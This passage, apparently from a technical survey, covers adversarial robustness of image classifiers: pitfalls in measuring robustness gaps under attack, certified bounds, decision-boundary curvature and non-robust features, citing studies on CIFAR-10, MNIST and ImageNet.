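Attacks can contain mistakes too. In the first version of that evaluation, a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times the budget ε. An attack gives a valid lower bound on the gap only if every perturbation stays within ε, so the corrected study saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program.

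AutoAttack can also fail when the gradients are usable, if its objective doesn't suit the defence. Some defences give every real class a "dummy" twin and train the network to assign attacked images to it. If the network answers "dummy cat", the system reports "cat". AutoAttack tries to raise any other score above the score for "cat", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", which leaves the final answer correct. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) lowered the scores of both twins together. The adversarial accuracy of a leading defence of this kind on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.61% to 29.52%, so AutoAttack had understated its gap by at least 29 points.

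Adversarially trained networks have held up much better. The gap for Mądry and colleagues' network grew by only 3 points in the table, and Croce and colleagues report that the two best attacks on it differed by 0.03 points. Masking can still occur in these networks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that some training settings make TRADES models look more robust than they are.

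### Warning signs

Several results suggest that an attack has missed adversarial examples:

- **A one-step attack does better than one with many steps, or an attack without gradients does better than one with them.** *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) treats either result as a possible sign of masking. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.
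- **More attempts make a large difference.** AutoAttack left the model by Xiao and colleagues at 18.50%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced this to 7.40%.
- **Accuracy rises as the budget grows.** True adversarial accuracy can't do this. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that the results of APGD did not change steadily with the budget on one network trained to read voting marks.
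- **Many gradients are exactly zero.** The same study traced zero gradients in two other networks to the limits of computer arithmetic, since the networks were often almost completely certain of their answers.
- **Accuracy stays high at a huge budget.** Once the budget is large enough to turn every image grey, no classifier can do better than always naming the most common class.
- **The loss is jagged around an image.** Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues plotted the loss of Ensemble everything everywhere and found sharp spikes in which a gradient search gets stuck.
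- **The attack misses adversarial examples that are known to exist.** The same researchers retrained the last layer of that model so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

A model can pass all these checks and still have adversarial examples that nobody has found. The most informative test is an attack designed for that model. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. The defence performed well when attackers computed gradients through the compression step, but its accuracy collapsed when they used a substitute for those gradients or no gradients.

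### Limiting the gap from above

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes a given prediction. Since certified accuracy can't exceed true adversarial accuracy, certificates and an attack together enclose the gap:

clean accuracy − accuracy under attack ≤ gap ≤ clean accuracy − certified accuracy

One way to certify robustness is to limit a network's Lipschitz constant, which turns a logit margin into a guaranteed minimum distance to the decision boundary. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent results, using networks with a constant of 1. Its best CIFAR-10 model has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14). The gap is therefore at most 11.0 points, whereas the standard network that Paiton and colleagues measured had a gap of about 44 points at a smaller budget of 0.1. At 108/255 (about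 0.42), the *LipNeXt* model has 55.8% certified accuracy, so it certifies 60% of the images it classifies correctly. The median margin for correctly classified images must therefore be above 0.42, about four times the estimate for the standard network. On ImageNet, the best *LipNeXt* model at 36/255 has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy, so its gap is at most 15.8 points.

Randomised smoothing works with any network. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give the guaranteed ℓ2 distance as

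r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is 0.32. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so it limits the gap of the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The probabilities are estimates, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues put this chance below 0.1% in typical use. But each image needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network, and most studies certify no more than 1,000 images.

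For ℓ∞ budgets, a verification program can track the range of values that each layer could produce. Mao and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the maximum lies between 0 and 2. The output then also lies between 0 and 2 and can never be negative. In a large network these ranges soon become too wide to prove anything, unless training has kept them narrow.

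Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in this way, then attacked and certified them. The table shows their results for one such method, MTL-IBP, and for ordinary adversarial training with PGD on the same network design.

| Training and ℓ∞ budget | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 11.1 to 14.4 |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 18.3 to 18.9 |
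| PGD, 8/255 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% | 42.8 to 78.7 |

At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network classified 78.8% of the test images correctly. The attack changed the answer on 11.1% of the test images and the verifier certified 64.4%, which leaves 3.3% on which neither succeeded. At 8/255 only 0.6% remain undecided, so the attack missed very few images, if any. Networks trained to allow this precision have much lower clean accuracy than the same design after standard training, which reaches 91.27%.

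For the PGD-trained network, the certificate gives no useful upper limit on the gap. The boundary may be only slightly closer than the attack suggests, but nobody has proved this. Verification gets harder as networks grow, so the gaps published on RobustBench for large adversarially trained models are also lower bounds. The main reason to think these bounds are nearly exact is that stronger attacks have so far changed the results for such models very little.

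## What the gap does and does not show about the boundary's curvature

Even if measured perfectly, the gap depends only on the distance from each image to its nearest boundary point, so a flat boundary and a sharply curved one can produce the same gap. Telling them apart requires another measurement, such as the error rate under random noise or the second derivatives of the network's scores.

### Three boundaries at the same distance

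Suppose an image x has a margin of 0.23 in the ℓ2 norm under each of three classifiers. The first has a flat boundary near x. The second has a spherical boundary of radius 0.23 centred on x, with the wrong label everywhere outside it. The third assigns the wrong label only inside a ball of radius 1 whose surface comes within 0.23 of x, so its boundary bends away from x on every side. If the same were true of every test image, the three classifiers would have identical gaps at every ℓ2 budget. The gap would be zero for budgets below 0.23 and equal to clean accuracy for budgets of 0.23 or more.

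The margin limits how tightly the boundary can curve round an image x. At the boundary point nearest to x, the boundary can't curve round x more tightly than a sphere centred on x would, or some other boundary point would be nearer. As Paiton and colleagues note, the radius of any such bend must be at least the distance to the image. Curvature is 1 divided by this radius, so the curvature towards the image can be at most 9.1 for a standard network with a typical margin of 0.11, and at most 1.2 for a robust network with a typical margin of 0.84. A small gap at a large budget therefore rules out the tightest bends round most correctly classified images, but it doesn't limit how sharply the boundary bends away from them.

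### Principal curvature

The decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 dimensions, one fewer than the space around it, and it can bend by a different amount in each of them. To calculate the bending, take the correct class i, a wrong class j and the difference between their scores, F(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x), which is zero on the boundary between the two classes. At a boundary point, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary. The Hessian H, which is the matrix of F's second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes from place to place. If v is a direction of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature in that direction is

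κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖₂

With this sign convention, κ is positive where the boundary curves around the image and negative where it curves away. A sphere of radius R centred on the image has κ = 1/R in every direction, and a plane has κ = 0. Over a short distance t, the boundary departs from its tangent plane by about κt²/2, which is 0.005 for κ = 1 and t = 0.1.

The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of −H/‖∇F‖₂ after restricting H to directions along the boundary. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 of them at each boundary point, including the largest and smallest values that κ takes there. The average of all 3,071 is the mean curvature.

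Multiplying every score by ten makes both H and ∇F ten times larger but leaves κ unchanged, because the boundary hasn't moved. A large Hessian alone therefore doesn't show that the boundary is sharply curved. Curvature is also harder to measure in networks whose units output either their input or zero. The second derivatives of these networks are zero almost everywhere, and their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at folds. Researchers either replace these units with smooth ones or compare the gradients at two nearby points.

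### Random noise as a test of flatness

Noise provides a simpler test. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, and suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has, so the error rate μ under noise is

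μ = Φ(−s/σ), which gives s = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through the case of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the boundary lies at s = 0.23. The noise itself is much longer. Its typical length is σ√d for an image with d values, or 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 on CIFAR-10, about 24 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions the same noise would have a length of only 0.17.

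A network can therefore withstand large random perturbations and still fail on very small adversarial ones, even if its boundary has no unusual features. This pattern surprised Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. The noise test also distinguishes the three boundaries described above.

| Boundary | Curvature | Margin | Error under noise with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere centred on the image | 4.3 in every direction | 0.23 | about 100% |
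| Flat plane | 0 | 0.23 | 1% |
| Surface of a ball beside the image | −1 in every direction | 0.23 | about 0% |

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary is flat, the distance to it along a random direction is typically about √d times the margin. If an attacker can choose the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace, the distance falls to about √(d/m) times the margin. For a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 0.11, the distance is about 6.1 along a single random direction, but only 1.1 in a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions.

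They extended the result to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough. To measure curvature, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary at each point and stays on one side, then take the smallest of these balls over the whole boundary between two classes. When m is 1% of d, the theorem requires this ball to have a radius of at least 500 times the margin. This condition is sufficient, but the √(d/m) rule might also hold for boundaries that bend more.

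Fawzi and colleagues could not measure this curvature in real networks, so they tested the rule on four networks with 1,000 images each. Under the rule, the boundary should be 10 times the margin away in random subspaces with 1% of the dimensions. The measured average was 10.4 times for two ImageNet networks, 10.5 for an MNIST network and 11.0 for a CIFAR-10 network. In two-dimensional slices, the boundary looked almost straight except at sharp corners where the regions of two wrong classes met. A slice shows only one of the thousands of directions along the boundary, so the close match in distances is stronger evidence.

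Ford and colleagues ran the noise test on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to what a flat boundary would give. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time, which would put a flat boundary 0.11 away, and PGD found an error at 0.12. The noisy copies were typically 2.8 from the original. Averaging many of the misclassified copies cancelled most of the noise and gave an image that was still misclassified but only 0.33 from the original, as one would expect if the random errors lay across a single broad boundary.

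The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the prediction for a flat boundary, with its boundary further from the images than its errors under noise implied. One possible reason is that the network has several boundaries at similar distances. If each of the nine wrong classes lay behind its own flat boundary at the same distance, in perpendicular directions, a total error of 1% at σ = 0.1 would imply that each boundary was 0.31 away, compared with 0.23 for a single flat boundary. A boundary that bends gently round the image in many directions would have the same effect.

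### What the noise test can miss

The noise test is far more sensitive to some kinds of curvature than to others. Part of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary, and if the boundary bends, this changes the distance left to cross. The average change in direction k is κₖσ²/2, so noise affects a gently curved boundary roughly as it would a flat one at the distance

s − (σ²/2) · (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ₃₀₇₁)

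The error rate therefore depends mostly on the sum of the principal curvatures. With s = 0.23 and σ = 0.1 again, a curvature of only 0.005 in every direction raises the error rate from 1% to about 6%, because thousands of tiny shifts add up. A curvature of 2 in one direction and none in the others raises it to only 1.4%. If half the directions have a curvature of 0.05 and the other half −0.05, the shifts cancel and the error rate is about 1.1%. A good match with the flat formula rules out a boundary that bends consistently one way, but the boundary could still curve strongly in a few directions.

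Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that deep networks do have such directions. They wanted to explain why a single small perturbation can change the labels of most images. For flat boundaries, their bound on the length of this perturbation grows with the square root of the number of dimensions spanned by the perpendiculars to the boundary. In deep networks this number is so large that the bound can't explain why much shorter perturbations work in practice. They prove that shorter ones exist if the boundary bends around many images along the same few directions, and report that deep networks meet this condition. This is compatible with the results of Fawzi and colleagues, because a random direction is very unlikely to line up with these few.

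A network can also resist adversarial perturbations well but tolerate noise poorly. Ford and colleagues examined the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against small ℓ∞ perturbations. It classified 98.4% of clean digits correctly, but only 78.2% after Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was added. A standard network's accuracies were 99.2% and 96.9%. The robust network seems to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either dark or light. Thresholding removes the effect of any small change to a pixel, but larger random changes push many pixels across the threshold, and the resulting boundary is far from a single plane.

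### Curvature of the loss

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* was an early test of whether adversarial training works by reducing curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained standard networks for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. They estimated the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixel values at 100 random test images by comparing gradients at nearby points. The eigenvalues shrank sharply after the extra training, and slices through the boundary looked flatter.

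The networks' accuracy under weak and strong attacks also indicated that the extra training had made the loss closer to linear. If the loss were exactly linear around an image, one gradient-sign step would be the best possible ℓ∞ attack. At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the additional steps reduced accuracy much less.

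They also derived a formula that connects the curvature of the loss to the margin. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g the gradient of the loss at the image, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If a quadratic function describes the loss well near the image, the margin is at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

and it equals this value when g points in the most curved direction. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the margin is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.73 when ν = 1 and 0.36 when ν = 10. The loss accelerates on the way to the boundary, so the attacker gets there sooner.

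Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, but here a more linear network is more robust. Both can be true, because a linear classifier with a steep slope has small margins, while removing curvature without changing the loss or slope at the image makes the margins larger.

To test whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to reduce it directly. Their method, CURE, takes a trained network and adds a penalty to its loss ℓ:

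‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is the vector of the gradient's signs, scaled to length 1, and h is a small step. The penalty is large when the gradient changes quickly along z. Unlike adversarial training, CURE doesn't train the network to label attacked images correctly. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 20-step PGD, with the gaps calculated from the accuracies.

| Training | ResNet-18: clean | Adversarial | Gap | WideResNet-28: clean | Adversarial | Gap |
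|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.9 | 94.6% | 0.0% | 94.6 |
| CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% | 44.9 | 83.1% | 41.4% | 41.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% | 35.7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 41.5 |

CURE removed more than half the gap in both designs. On the larger network, its gap was almost the same as that of adversarial training, but its clean and adversarial accuracy were both about 4 points lower. The larger network still had an adversarial accuracy of 41.1% under 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% under a gradient-free attack. These checks make severe gradient masking less likely, but the experiment came before AutoAttack, so the true gaps may be larger.

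This is good evidence that lower curvature of the loss can produce robustness, but weaker evidence about the shape of the boundary, because a curved loss can have a flat boundary. In logistic regression, for example, the loss curves across the boundary, but the boundary itself is always flat. CURE also penalizes curvature in the direction given by the gradient's signs, which leads towards the boundary, while the boundary's own curvature describes how it bends in directions along it.

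Reducing the curvature of a network's activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its input, doesn't always improve adversarial accuracy either. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this curvature. One function they used was the smooth curve (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx)), whose largest second derivative is α/4. They adversarially trained networks with different values of α and tested them with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarial accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and lower on either side. They attribute the decline above 10 to sharper curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is also distinct from the curvature of the decision boundary. They trained each setting only once, but the same range was best for three training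 methods and two network designs.

### Measuring the boundary itself

Paiton and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the boundary itself. They compared standard and robust versions of two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, on the same 100 CIFAR-10 images they used to measure margins.

For each image, Paiton and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the shortest perturbation that produced a wrong label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. Every altered image had to stay within the valid range of pixel values. To explore the space between these directions, they drew 100 random combinations at a time, first from a few directions and then from more, and used a binary search to find where each combination crossed the boundary.

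The distance to the boundary increased slowly and smoothly with each added direction. For the standard ResNet-50, 89 of the 100 images were within 0.25 of the boundary even along the tenth direction. Between the directions, the boundary was occasionally much further away, but this was less common in the robust networks. These results count against the early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples occupy rare, isolated pockets. A narrow pocket would bring the boundary close in only a few directions and leave it far away between them.

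The curvature measurements used ResNet-50 networks trained with a smooth activation function, so that second derivatives existed. They covered 50 of the images, with ten boundary points for each. Near each point, the boundary was rewritten as the graph of a function of 3,071 variables, and the principal curvatures were calculated from that function's derivatives.

They checked the method on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/r for radius r. Their own calculation was correct to within rounding error. A formula from earlier work by Poole and colleagues had an average error of 0.5 on a circle of radius 1. This seems to be because the formula returns one value for each dimension of the surrounding space, so a circle gets the correct value of 1 and an extra 0. If so, the formula is right for directions along the boundary, and the extra value matters little in 3,072 dimensions.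 Another published version, which didn't scale the gradient to length 1, was sometimes wrong by several orders of magnitude.

At every boundary point examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In standard networks the mean curvature near images tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away in more directions, or more sharply, than it bent towards the image. Noise should therefore cause somewhat fewer errors than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance.

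The boundary curved much more in the directions where it lay closest than in random directions. Adversarial training flattened it, especially in those closest directions. The difference between directions helps explain why noise experiments had found that standard networks have almost flat boundaries. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions and gives little weight to the few in which the boundary bends most.

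The robust networks also tended to have a greater variety of wrong classes near each image. In the ResNet-50, the variety increased for eight of the ten original classes. This fits the suggestion that robust networks make more errors under noise than their margins imply because several boundaries surround each image.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy does. The two standard networks closely resembled each other. The robust WideResNet had larger margins than the robust ResNet, but this difference was small compared with that between standard and robust training. The conclusion rests on two designs and two kinds of training, with one training run for each CIFAR-10 network. The curvature measurements for the WideResNet used only ten images and eight directions. Five repeated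 runs on MNIST gave consistent results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. It is less clear whether the finding would hold for networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations or for networks without smooth activation functions.

Among these networks, those with smaller gaps had flatter boundaries. But the gap alone would not have shown this, because adversarial training could have moved the boundary away from the images without flattening it.

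### Whether robust boundaries must be more complex

Other researchers have argued that robust classifiers need more complex boundaries than standard ones, which seems to contradict the finding that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks where robust classifiers provably need more complexity. In one, the label y is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of the input equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A simple linear rule takes the sign of the coordinates' sum.

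With 40,000 coordinates, the total is on average 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 200, so the linear rule is right about 99.997% of the time. Random changes of up to 0.5 in each coordinate mostly cancel, so they hardly affect the total. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can move every coordinate in the same direction, which shifts the total by 20,000 and makes the rule wrong every time. The linear rule therefore has a gap of almost 100 points, even though its boundary is flat and it tolerates random noise very well. No other linear rule avoids the problem. But a rule that rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up removes the attacker's changes, so its gap is zero.

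The rounding rule also shows that a boundary can be flat near the data and complex overall. With three coordinates, the rule outputs the majority sign. Its boundary consists of the points where one coordinate is zero and the other two have opposite signs, which makes six flat pieces that meet at right angles. The linear rule's boundary is a single plane. Both rules classify the input (1, 1, −1) as +1, but its ℓ∞ margin is 1/3 under the linear rule and 1 under the rounding rule. The rounding rule's boundary has zero curvature at (0, 1, −1), one of its closest points to this input. The extra complexity is in the corners further away. The robust MNIST network that thresholds its pixels appears to work in much the same way.

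Nakkiran gives another example in which "complex" refers to computing time. The input contains a weak signal that reveals the label, along with strong signals from which the label is extremely hard to calculate. A standard classifier can use the weak signal. An attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to do the hard calculation, which may take exponentially longer. Nakkiran suggests that clean and adversarial accuracy might conflict because the networks are too simple, even when a classifier with high accuracy on both exists. These constructions prove that this is possible, but they don't show that photographs have the same structure.

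Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, looked for evidence in real images, measuring a boundary's complexity by its number of flat segments. For each training image and each other class, they took the image's nearest neighbours in that class, as many as the image has dimensions. A single plane can separate the image from these neighbours. They then found the weighted average of the neighbours that is closest to the image. If a robust classifier must give this point the same label as the image, one plane is no longer enough, because any plane with all the neighbours on one side has their weighted averages on that side too.

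On CIFAR-10, the shortest distance from any image to such a point was 0.578, less than half the distance of 1.375 between the two closest training images of different classes. Kienitz and colleagues conclude that a robust boundary needs more segments at budgets between these values. Their conclusion depends on the point belonging to the image's class, but most of the points they looked at were blurred pictures with no recognisable object. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the method did not show that extra segments were needed.

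They also tested 13 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the 132 closest points of this kind and compared them with standard-trained networks of the same designs. In the four pairs with figures in the main paper, the robust networks gave the point the same label as the original image in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the standard networks. If a network also labels the neighbours correctly, its boundary must bend or fold between them and the point. Robust networks therefore seem to need this extra fold more often, at least at these 132 points. These points are a tiny share of the 450,000 combinations of image and class, and the experiment did not count the segments in any network's boundary.

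The two sets of findings concern different properties and, partly, different distances. Paiton and colleagues measured how sharply the boundary bends at particular points, and found that adversarial training flattened it more near the images than further away. Their robust networks had an ℓ2 training budget of 0.5, which is below the 0.578 at which extra segments become necessary in Kienitz and colleagues' argument. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows much longer perturbations. Changing just 340 of an image's 3,072 values by this amount gives an ℓ2 length above 0.578. A network trained at 8/255 could therefore have both a flatter boundary close to most images and more folds between the classes. To check this, someone would have to measure the curvature and count the segments in the same network.

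## The directions in which the boundary lies closest to an image

The margin is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes a network's answer, and the direction of that perturbation shows which features of the image the network relies on. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, gave an example where the direction is easy to interpret. They made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds. Its weights were near zero on the left and roughly equal on the right. The shortest path to the boundary therefore barely changes the noise and visibly turns the right half grey.

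For a standard network trained on photographs, the shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary usually looks like noise. It may contain information about the class that people can't see, or the boundary may just happen to run close to the images in directions that carry no such information.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the noise is informative. Their definitions build on the classification task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

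E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every image in the worst permitted way:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. In Nakkiran's task with 40,000 weakly informative coordinates, the scaled sum of the coordinates is such a feature. Its average agreement with the label is 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, but an attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.5 lowers it to about −23. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

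To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Train a standard network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and perturb the image so that the network assigns it to that class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a cat may now have the label "ship".
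4. Train a new network on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways, at random or by always taking the next class in the list. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "fish".

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
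|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With next-class labels, every cat in the training set has the label "deer", so a network that learned only what people can see would call the test cats deer and score close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right, so the perturbations must have contained information that also helps classify unaltered images.

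Goh was one of several researchers who replied. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he found that the perturbations slightly shift some robust features towards the random labels, which gives a new network a little visible information to learn from. He could get only a small amount of test accuracy this way, and this shift can't explain the next-class result, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. Goh also noted that the definition of a non-robust feature would include a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but answer that a network trained on such mixtures would not have done well on unaltered images.

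Nakkiran's objection limits the conclusion more. He constructed adversarial perturbations that don't fool other networks, and found that a new network couldn't learn to classify from them. Some adversarial examples are therefore only faults in one network. Ilyas and colleagues agree, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. They also found that adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the mislabelled images. This is what one would expect if different networks learn similar non-robust features.

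A second experiment gives some idea of how much these features contribute to the gap. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, generated a new image that produced nearly the same values in the network's last hidden layer. The new images should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a network on these images without adversarial training. The gaps below are calculated from the accuracies they report on CIFAR-10.

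| Training | Clean | Gap at ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Gap at ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 90.8 | 95.3 |
| Standard, images generated from a robust network | 85.40% | 37.2 | 63.6 |
| Standard, images generated from a standard network | 87.68% | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 8.4 | 19.9 |

Changing only the images removed more than half the gap at 0.25 and a third of it at 0.5. Images generated in the same way from a standard network had little effect, so the generation process itself doesn't explain the improvement. But the remaining gap is far larger than the gap after adversarial training.

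### Margins in chosen directions

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured an image's margin in chosen subspaces, meaning the length of the shortest perturbation within the subspace that changes the prediction. They estimated it with a version of DeepFool that searches only within that subspace.

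The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. A deep network learned the task perfectly. Its boundary was close to the data only in the informative direction, where the median margin was 2.5. The median margin was 12.4 in the space of the other 99 directions and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace of them.

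Nobody knows in advance which directions are informative in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins at different frequencies. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies describe fine detail. In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, margins were more even across frequencies.

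To test whether this pattern comes from the design of the networks or from the data, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new pattern did not exactly mirror the old one. The directions of small margin therefore depend on where the data contain useful information.

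A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, keeping a 16-by-16 block of the 32-by-32 frequencies, had large margins at high frequencies. Its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 points lower than that of a network trained on the original images. A few extra epochs on filtered images had the same effect on a network already trained on the originals. Without them, such a network classified only 27.45% of filtered images correctly, so it had been using the fine detail.

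Adversarial training increased the margins at all frequencies, but most at high ones. This is surprising because the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network were mostly low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that a network could separate either by a small difference in one direction or by a pattern of alternating bands in a perpendicular direction. The network used the bands when the difference was below 0.2, but abruptly switched to using only the difference when it was above 0.5. Slightly shifting the training points in the first direction therefore changed the margin in the second.

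Large margins in many directions do not guarantee a small gap, because an attacker needs only one direction in which the boundary is close. The filtered network may still have had small margins at low frequencies. In ordinary networks, an image also has many close directions. Paiton and colleagues measured 50 for each image.

### Adding dimensions that contain no information

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added directions in which the training images never vary. They spread out the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image and filled the spaces between them with a constant value. In their main experiment, a 32-by-32 image became 160 by 160, and 24 of every 25 pixels held that constant value. An attacker could change every pixel, original or added, by up to 8/255.

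The added pixels raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. When Bai and colleagues reset the added pixels in the attacked images to their constant value and kept the changes to the real pixels, accuracy rose to 86.25%. They conclude that training created steep increases in the loss along the added directions, and that the attacks mostly followed those directions. In their view, the network gained accuracy by making the loss steeper in directions away from the data, which explains why accuracy and robustness conflict.

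The experiment shows that a network can have a very close boundary in directions that never varied during training. It gives much weaker support to the explanation of the conflict. The original network's accuracy under AutoAttack was already 0.01%, so it had almost no robustness to lose, and the gap widened by 5 points only because clean accuracy rose. The original clean accuracy was also low for a ResNet-18, which reached 94.9% in the work of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Bai and colleagues used a first layer that moves two pixels at a time, which discards detail in a small image, so some of the rise in clean accuracy may come from enlarging the images.

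The recovery to 86.25% does not measure adversarial accuracy either, because the attacks did not account for the reset. An attacker who knew about it would concentrate on the real pixels. Even one of the attacks that were run, a simple ten-step one, left only 60.02% accuracy after the reset. It did more damage than AutoAttack, which suggests that AutoAttack was optimized against the wrong model, the one without the reset.

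Other results in the same study suggest that the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on the steep directions. Bai and colleagues varied the spacing of the real pixels and the stride, which is the number of pixels that the first layer's filters move at each step. In the four settings where the stride was a multiple of the spacing, clean accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.4%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.01% or below even after the reset. This is probably because each filter weight then always falls on the same kind of pixel, real or added, so training can shrink the weights on the added pixels to almost nothing. These networks were more accurate than the original, but attacks could defeat them through the real pixels alone.

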